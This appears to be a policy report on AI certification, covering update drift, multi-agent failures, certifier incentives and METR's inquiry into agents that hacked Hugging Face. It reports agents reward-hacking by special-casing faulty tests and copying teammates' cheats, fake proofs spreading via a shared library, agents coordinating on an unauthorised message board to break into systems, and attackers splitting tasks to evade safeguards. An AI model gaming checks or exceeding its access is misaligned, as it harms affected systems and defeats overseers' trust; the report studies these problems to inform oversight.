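A certifier can identify a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, more precisely than the rest of an AI system. It can record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any of the numbers changes, to establish which model it tested. But most customers reach a model through an interface to the developer's computers, and the developer can change the filters, instructions or computing time behind that interface without changing the version name. Another company may then add its own documents and tools to make a product.

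| What the certifier examines | What the certificate could state | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | This exact file showed certain abilities in certain tests | The effect of filters, instructions and tools |
| A version behind an interface | The service resisted a specified attack with these settings | Later changes to the settings, and what customers build |
| A product with its tools and instructions | The product met the requirements for a stated use | Other uses, and other products built on the same model |
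| An organisation | The company follows stated procedures | Whether any particular model is safe |

What the certifier should test depends on the danger. If thieves might steal Wren's weights, a test of its filters offers little assurance, because the thieves can run the model without them. If a hospital's assistant might recommend the wrong dose, the certifier has to test that assistant with its instructions and its access to patients' records.

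The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, is considering how to test products built on models that other companies supply. In August 2026, it asked for comments in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency would evaluate the final product that users see. The FDA also asked whether model developers could file confidential information about a model for device makers to refer to, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An AI certifier could likewise test Wren once and then test each product built on it. The product tests would be shorter but still necessary.

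### Small changes can make a different system

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant, built on a certified version of Wren, that summarises patients' records. Any of these ordinary changes could leave the hospital with a system that nobody has tested:

- The developer retrains Wren on recent medical research, and its answers on other subjects change too.
- The product's maker rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
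- The maker adds a tool for ordering drugs. A mistake that used to produce a wrong sentence can now produce a wrong prescription.
- The hospital fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own letters, and weakens its safeguards without noticing.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured how far the effects of retraining spread. They gave several models narrow updates, for example in medicine or law, and compared the models' answers before and after, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Only about 7–36% of the answers that changed were within the intended scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers outside medicine, and 7.7% of all answers outside medicine switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy on these questions rose by 1.1 points overall, so a certifier that checked only the average score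 would have seen just a slight improvement.

This is a problem for any scheme that retests only the part that changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a fresh evaluation of the system after major ones. That works well when each part has a separate function. But the purpose of an update to a language model doesn't reliably predict which behaviour will change, so a targeted test may miss the change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) also describes how patches to the software around a model can each pass their own tests but produce unsafe behaviour together.

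### Keeping a certificate up to date

One remedy is to require a new assessment after every substantial change, as the AI Act does, but it is hard to decide which changes count as substantial. If most updates count, repairs have to wait for approval, as they do for certified encryption products. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers of medical AI in Europe to sell a model that never changes, even though its accuracy can decline as patients and medical practice change. If few updates count, people use a changed system under an old certificate. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that even an update within the assessed limits can mislead users who have learned when to trust the previous version.

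The FDA lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance, under a power that Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
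2. A protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make the software faster, provided its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, finds it 20% faster and equally accurate, and releases it without a new application. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, but has to apply again because the plan doesn't cover that change.

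Companies have used such plans. The makers of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, retrained it under one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original accuracy targets and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

Most AI devices are authorised without such a plan, however. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024. That would leave only 15 for the other two years, so the researchers may have counted differently.

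A plan for Wren could cover some routine updates. For example, the developer might propose an update that makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests, to be released only if a specified team of attackers does no better than before. But the plan could not describe in advance a jump in ability that surprises the developer's engineers, which is the change a certifier of frontier models would most want to examine. The AI Act also exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

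Usama and Qadir propose a way to check that an update stayed within its plan. Before training, the developer commits to a set of inputs on which it intends to change the model's answers. Afterwards, it runs the old and new models on the same requests and counts the answers that changed outside that set, which doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Ordinary updates usually changed too many answers outside the set. When Usama and Qadir also trained the new model to keep the old model's answers there, they could certify, from a few hundred to a few thousand samples, that no more than 5% of those answers had changed.

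Five per cent is a loose limit for dangerous behaviour, and four such updates could together change up to 20% of the answers that none of them was supposed to affect. The method also works only where answers are easy to compare, as in multiple-choice tests. In open-ended chat, 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses differed in substance only because the computer had processed the requests in different batches, and no update passed.

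Periodic audits can catch changes that nobody planned or reported. Annual visits are reasonable for checking a company's procedures, but a developer may release several models between visits. The FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating standard tests and having clinicians review samples of a device's work. Lenz notes that the FDA's current rules call for new tests after a design change, but an AI product's performance can drift even when its design stays the same.

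The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past. This would be riskier for a certifier without public powers, because it could respond to bad results only by withdrawing its certificate.

Expiry dates deal with changes outside the model, such as cheaper computing and new methods of attack. The four years that the AI Act allows would be far too long for a frontier model. Six months might be short enough, if laboratories could retest that quickly. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that an authority can suspend at any time after an incident or an unapproved change, with an electronic register that insurers, regulators and operators can check. Such a register would be useful, but somebody would still have to discover and report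 the incident.

### Certified parts, unsafe whole

Suppose a company runs one agent that can read customers' records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can send emails but can't open the records. Each would pass a test for leaking data, but if they can exchange messages, they can leak the records together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome separately may reach it jointly, so checking each agent separately doesn't guarantee that they are safe together.

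Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They also prove, more broadly, that no algorithm can decide for every possible agent with a general-purpose computer whether it will run a dangerous program. The proof builds on the halting problem, the result that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the answer can be computed in principle, but this may take impossibly long.

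These results rule out a universal checker of agents, but they don't prevent a certifier from establishing something narrower about one agent, such as that it can call only three named tools. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs despite the halting problem. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that certification can only be an imperfect safeguard, but the same is true of certification for ordinary products such as kettles.

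Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that split its campaign into pieces and gave them to separate sub-agents to get around the model's safeguards. A safeguard that judges each request separately is weak against this, because a single piece may look harmless even though the whole campaign is harmful.

### One failure in a thousand

Agents can also fail together without communicating. If 1,000 hospitals each run one agent, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, then on average one agent fails per day.

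If the failures are independent, the chance that no agent fails on a given day is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. On most other days one, two or three agents fail, and the remaining hospitals can help. The chance that all of them fail at once is 0.001¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same model, and that they fail only when something, such as an unusual date, triggers a single flaw in all of them at once. On 999 days out of 1,000 no agent fails, and on the remaining day every agent does. The hospitals should expect such a day about once every three years.

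| | Average failures per day | Chance of no failures | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 37% | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ |
| One model, one shared flaw | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two models with 500 agents each and unrelated flaws | 1 | 99.8% | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |

A certifier that tests one agent will measure the same failure rate in all three cases. To tell them apart, it would have to know how many hospitals depend on each model and whether the same event would reach all of them. Dividing the hospitals between two models makes a large failure twice as likely but a total failure a thousand times less likely. These figures hold only if the two models' flaws are unrelated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on overlapping data and similar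 models may converge on the same strategies, even when competing firms run them.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, analyze a general version of this problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They show that the danger from a shared model never drops below a certain level, however many agents there are. They argue that monitoring cannot remove this remaining danger, so governments should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their argument about monitoring assumes that nobody can intercept an irreversible action. That assumption fits a bank transfer that clears in a second, but if agents corrupt records over several days, somebody watching could still limit the damage.

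### Vaid's experiments on cheating

A fault can also start with one agent and spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, so the largest experiment contributes 9,167 to the total but had only 2,292 agents.

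Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited code that singled out particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the test. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that gave the wrong answer for that one input to pass the test.

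In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
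| New problem and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| New problem and empty record, without having seen one | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| Network of 256 agents, without a cheating neighbour | 2% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. A third of the agents that saw these cheats still copied them. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, but a rejected cheat also shows them code that passes the test.

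A single sentence in the instructions also had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A certificate based on one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's behaviour under another.

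In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. It then disappeared, and none of the agents cheated on the next problem.

Other models behaved differently. When the record contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that does well in one set-up may not do well in another.

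The experiments show that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often it does in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem that honest agents could not pass. In September 2026, tbreak reported a case at Google DeepMind in which nobody had planted a cheat. One of 100 agents working on mathematical problems found a hole in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread through the agents' shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Some agents noticed, warned others and filed complaints, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop it.

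### Checking each bank and watching the whole system

Bank regulators ran into the same difficulty long before AI. Microprudential supervision means checking whether each bank can survive its own losses, while macroprudential supervision means watching for dangers that arise from many banks together. For example, a cautious bank may sell some of its assets when prices fall. If every bank does so at once, prices fall further and all of them lose money, even though each would have passed its own check. After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments set up bodies to watch for such dangers, including the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

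A certifier that tests agents one at a time does only the microprudential half of the work, as does a supervisor that follows a single AI developer, however closely. Another body would have to find out how many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same version of Wren, and would need the legal right to ask them. It would also have to collect reports from many users quickly enough to notice that their agents were failing for the same reason, and would need the power to suspend a version or close a shared library, possibly within minutes. Anthropic observes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

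Suspending a model can also cause harm. If 1,000 hospitals depend on Wren, an order to switch it off stops all their agents at once, which is the failure the order was meant to prevent. A system-wide body would therefore also have to act earlier, for example by requiring essential services to keep a second model or a manual procedure ready.

Financial regulators already have some of these powers. The EU treats important technology suppliers to banks as critical infrastructure. Britain has a similar regime, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* expected the government to designate major AI providers under it by the end of 2026. The paper also warns that existing macroprudential tools deal with human failures and not with agents that affect one another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that public bodies have the capacity to monitor what agents do, and few of them outside finance have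 tried.

### What a certifier could still do

A certifier could test groups as well as individuals. It might put 16 copies of Wren in a team, plant one example of cheating that was accepted, and measure how many agents imitate it. It could repeat the test with a mixture of models, and with an agent that passes on malicious instructions. Vaid also recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. The certifier could not test every combination, since 20 certified agents can form 1,140 groups of three. It would have to choose a few standard groups, which an AI safety institute could design, and name them on the certificate.

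Certifiers could also check for the features that a monitoring body depends on. An agent could be required to carry a verifiable identity that shows who operates it and which model and version it uses, keep a log that its operator can't secretly alter, and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Tests for these features give clear results, and a laboratory can repeat them automatically after every update. However, a log only helps prevent harm if somebody reads it and can act on it.

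Institutes could also certify the workspace that agents share. Vaid suggests that a system should accept an agent's work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings should reach the team before acceptance. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A certifier could check that a workspace has such controls without knowing which agents will use it.

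## Does payment by the inspected company bias certifiers, and which remedies work?

Even a certifier with good tests may give a client a better result than it deserves, because the client usually chooses and pays the certifier and can replace it the next year. The Grenfell inquiry blamed this arrangement for much of what went wrong with the certification of the tower's cladding, but one disaster can't show how common the problem is. Researchers have measured this bias in other industries, and in the Indian state of Gujarat they also tested a remedy.

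### When does leniency pay?

Suppose a certifier has four clients, one of which makes Wren, the imaginary frontier model. Each client brings in $1 million in profit a year and would normally stay five more years, so each is worth $5 million.

Wren has failed its test. If the certifier reports the failure, there is a 50% chance that the developer will move to a rival, so reporting it costs the certifier an average of $2.5 million. If the certifier passes Wren anyway, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out. It would then lose its licence and all four clients, worth $20 million, so passing Wren costs an average of $1 million, which is $1.5 million less than reporting the failure.

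In general, leniency pays when

*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*

where *q* is the chance that a failed client leaves, *V* is what that client is worth, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss on detection. In this example, the chance of detection would have to exceed 12.5% before honesty paid better. Each remedy in the table changes one of the four terms.

| Remedy | What changes | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of leniency |
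|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| An outside body assigns the certifier and pays it a flat fee | *q* falls from 50% to 0 | $0 | $1 million |
| The developer has almost no other certifier to go to | *q* falls from 50% to 10% | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| The certifier must give up the client after one more year | *V* falls from $5 million to $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
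| A second team repeats some of the tests | *p* rises from 5% to 20% | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| The certifier also faces a $40 million fine | *L* rises from $20 million to $60 million | $2.5 million | $3 million |

In theory, any one of these remedies is enough to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty, but each has a weakness. A $40 million fine won't deter a firm that has only $20 million to lose. A certifier can give up a client without harm only if it can find another. Even when an outside body assigns the certifier, the developer could bribe it or hint at a job for the person who signs the report.

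A certifier with few clients is harder to keep honest. Its incentive depends on *p*, the chance that it is caught passing a client that should fail, and *q*, the chance that it loses a client by failing it. If its *N* clients are all worth the same and it would lose all of them if caught, it gains from honesty only when *p* is greater than *q*/*N*. When *q* is 50%, *p* must exceed 0.5% for a certifier with 100 clients and 50% for a certifier with one. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a specialised certifier would have very few clients.

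In the model, leniency is a deliberate calculation. Some psychologists think the bias is less conscious, and that auditors closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. If so, changing the incentives might achieve little.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures what comes out of the pipes and chimneys. The factories chose and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the rules already barred an auditing firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

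These safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 small and medium-sized factories that were subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly moved about half of them to new rules for two years:

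1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

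Towards the end, the colleges also checked some factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
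| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old rules, repeat checks found about 44% of readings over the limit, and auditors had passed roughly two-thirds of those. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The result also counts against the view that auditors can't be impartial, at least in work as simple as measuring smoke and waste water.

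Factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

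Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in over 70% of cases. For factories only slightly over the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Accurate reports changed behaviour where a severe penalty was likely, and an AI certifier's reports would need to be backed by similar penalties.

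The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, although they hadn't randomised that change separately. Auditors who had recently had a repeat check also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that they could be checked there too.

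The researchers think each part depends on the others. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting clients despite the checks.

The new rules ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

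### Would Gujarat's rules work for AI?

Repeat checks worked well in Gujarat because both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology, so a consistent gap was good evidence of false reporting. But two honest teams could disagree about Wren because one was better at bypassing its safeguards. Suppose a second team repeats 20% of the tests but can prove a false pass only half the time. The chance of detection is then 10%, leniency costs the certifier in the earlier example $2 million, and passing Wren becomes profitable again.

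Paying testers for accuracy has a similar problem, because it would reward them for matching the second team that repeats their tests, even if that team had missed something. An AI safety institute could reduce this risk by having its own best people repeat the tests, and by examining the first team's records as well as its verdict.

Random assignment would be harder too. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, each will expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon. Testers also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when an auditor has to invest a lot in learning about a client.

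### Competition makes vehicle testers more lenient

American states must test vehicle emissions in many areas, and most hire private garages to do it. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites for *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* and found that 27 states licensed several competing private firms, 11 ran the test centres themselves and one licensed a private monopoly.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. It found that cars were more likely to pass at garages with more competitors nearby, and that differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency by less than the one before. Competition had the largest effect on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.

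Garages that faced more competition were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, a likelihood represented by *q* in the model. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave were less inclined to become lenient. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

A garage stood to lose much more than the test fee, because a satisfied driver might come back for years of servicing and repairs worth thousands of dollars. An AI certifier that also sells consultancy would have the same reason to keep a client happy, even if the law fixed its certification fee.

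In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin studied vehicle inspection in Chile, where misreporting began as soon as a market had competing testers. When a competitor arrived, the share of older vehicles that passed at the existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. They also found that giving each local market to a single firm lowered the pass rate and permanently reduced emissions, without making the service worse. Firms still competed for the contract, but drivers could no longer shop around for a pass.

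Tougher standards alone may achieve much less. Pierce and Snyder report that when one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could hardly have repaired so many cars so quickly, so inspectors had probably adjusted the results.

Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so these studies are weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. The AI case is more worrying because a frontier developer could be a quarter of a certifier's business, and losing it would hurt the certifier much more than losing one driver among thousands hurts a garage.

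Credit rating is a closer comparison, since a few agencies rate very large companies that pay for their own ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that ratings rose when a third major agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between an agency paid by the companies it rates and one paid by investors. The agency paid by companies gave more generous ratings, particularly where it seemed to have more business at stake.

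This evidence is a problem for Hadfield's and Fathom's hope that competition among verifiers will improve AI testing, because verifiers could also compete on leniency. Many firms may be willing to enter the market. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though only a small part of it consisted of independent third-party firms.

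Chile's solution suggests a compromise. A government could hold a competition among certifiers every few years, judge them on the quality of their methods, and assign each winner a fixed group of developers. Certifiers would have a reason to invent better tests, and developers could not choose the certifier with the easiest test. The government would have to judge the methods well, which is difficult while the science is unsettled.

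### What makes factory auditors report more?

Clothing brands and other multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers in a Pakistani factory weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows had trapped some of them.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations in four situations:

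- The supplier paid for the audit, and not the company buying its goods.
- Someone on the team had audited the same supplier before.
- The team had less experience or less training in auditing.
- Every member of the team was a man.

The study covers only the violations that auditors reported, and it had no repeat inspections like Gujarat's to show how many they missed. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from the rest in ways that affect working conditions. It is therefore less certain than in Gujarat that payment caused the result, but both results are in the same direction.

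Central payment wouldn't change what the other findings describe. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to recheck known problems and gradually adopt the managers' point of view. A new team is more likely to notice something different. This supports rotating auditors, although Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation alone can leave most violations hidden.

Rotation would have a bigger downside in AI, because a tester who has spent months learning how a developer trains and monitors its models may be one of very few people able to spot a subtle problem. One option is to keep part of the team for several years and replace the rest, so that newcomers can question what their colleagues take for granted.

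Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the factory research, reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher academic qualifications did not. An AI verifier may therefore need to teach its machine-learning researchers how to question staff, sample records and follow up on evasive answers.

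### METR and the Hugging Face inquiry

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no money from AI companies. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses them from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* explains that several companies provide this access for METR's research even when METR isn't evaluating one of their models.

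Epoch AI, also a non-profit research group, does accept commissioned work from AI companies. Its *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI and a small benchmark project for Anthropic.

METR's arrangement came under scrutiny in summer 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. It then invited METR to investigate.

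Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how their tasks were scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also sets out the terms of the work:

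- OpenAI paid no fee, but METR used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed to exclude other subjects, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and its plans to fix them.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of these terms.

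METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations, citing intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The investigators needed the credits because the records were far too long for three people to read. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that its AI analysts made mistakes and may have judged the attackers too leniently, and says it could not rule out deliberate deception. Stan (2026) presented the credits as a warning for California's plan to approve independent verifiers in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

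The money is probably a minor issue. In its August *Updates*, METR reported new commitments of about $71 million over six months. The credits were worth less than 1% of that and couldn't be used to pay salaries.

METR depends much more on access. It says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. For METR, *V* in the model is the value of future access, which refusing fees does not reduce.

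A legal right of access would let METR publish a harsh report without risking its next investigation. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

METR has so far kept its access to OpenAI despite its candour. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and a Redwood colleague had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses. This is encouraging, but readers still can't tell which criticisms a more secure investigator would have added to the August report.

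### Clearinghouses and pooled funds

Two proposals would bring central payment to AI auditing. One, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), recommends a federal body that would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer this to a tester run entirely by the government, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

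The clearinghouse closely resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat package. Its four main recommendations do not specifically include repeat tests or pay for accuracy, although government oversight of auditors could cover both. Without such checks, an auditor might collect the fee and do little work.

Because the fees are opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result could also stay out of the scheme. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the factories submitted no report in a given year, and the dirtiest ones under the old rules seem to have been more likely not to submit. Congress could make membership compulsory or a condition of selling to the government.

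*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, and the amount would rise with each company's spending. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose the assessors.

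This would stop one developer from punishing an assessor by cancelling a contract. But a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a few companies could easily agree to reduce together when they disliked the results.

Koivula and Tlaie also point to conflicts of interest that no payment system removes. An assessor may own shares in an AI company from a previous job, or hope to work for the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, giving them a protected way to report interference, and penalising companies that retaliate.

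### Tested and untested remedies

| Remedy | Evidence from other industries | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central flat fees, repeat checks and accuracy pay together | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | Proposals cover assignment and central payment |
| One tester for each market | Study of changes in Chile's vehicle inspections | American laws and bills favour several verifiers |
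| Payment by someone other than the inspected company, without the rest of the package | Comparison of factory audits | Proposed |
| Rotation | Comparison of factory audits; not enough by itself in Gujarat | Proposed |
| Training in auditing | Comparison of factory audits | Mostly left to the auditors |
| Publication of results | None of these studies tested it | Illinois will require redacted reports |
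| Refusal of fees from developers | None of these studies tested it | METR's policy |

Publication raises the chance of detecting mistakes only if it gives outsiders enough information to find them. A one-page summary saying that Wren passed would give them little to check. They would need the test method, the number of attempts and, where it is safe to release them, the records of what the model did. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether publishing them would have helped.

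A government could test some of these remedies on AI, but there are too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment with whole companies. If it randomly moved three of six developers to a new system, even a result in which those three had the three most accurate reports would have a 1 in 20 chance of occurring by luck, because there are only 20 ways to choose three developers from six.

An AI safety institute could instead repeat a random fifth of verifiers' tests without warning. Verifiers might carry out several hundred tests a year across all developers, so within a year or two the institute would know how often they gave a pass that its own staff could not reproduce, and whether this happened more often when the developer had chosen the verifier.

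## How did certification fail in the breast implant and Boeing 737 MAX cases?

A certifier may miss a danger for reasons other than being paid by the client. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, audited the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for over a decade without noticing that PIP was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without properly understanding the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes. Judges and official investigators have documented what each certifier examined and what it did not.

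### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

PIP hired TÜV in 1997 under an EU directive on medical devices. The procedure resembled the one the AI Act now prescribes for some face-recognition systems. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory periodically to see whether staff followed it. It also examined a design file, which listed the implants' gel as a product of the American supplier Nusil.

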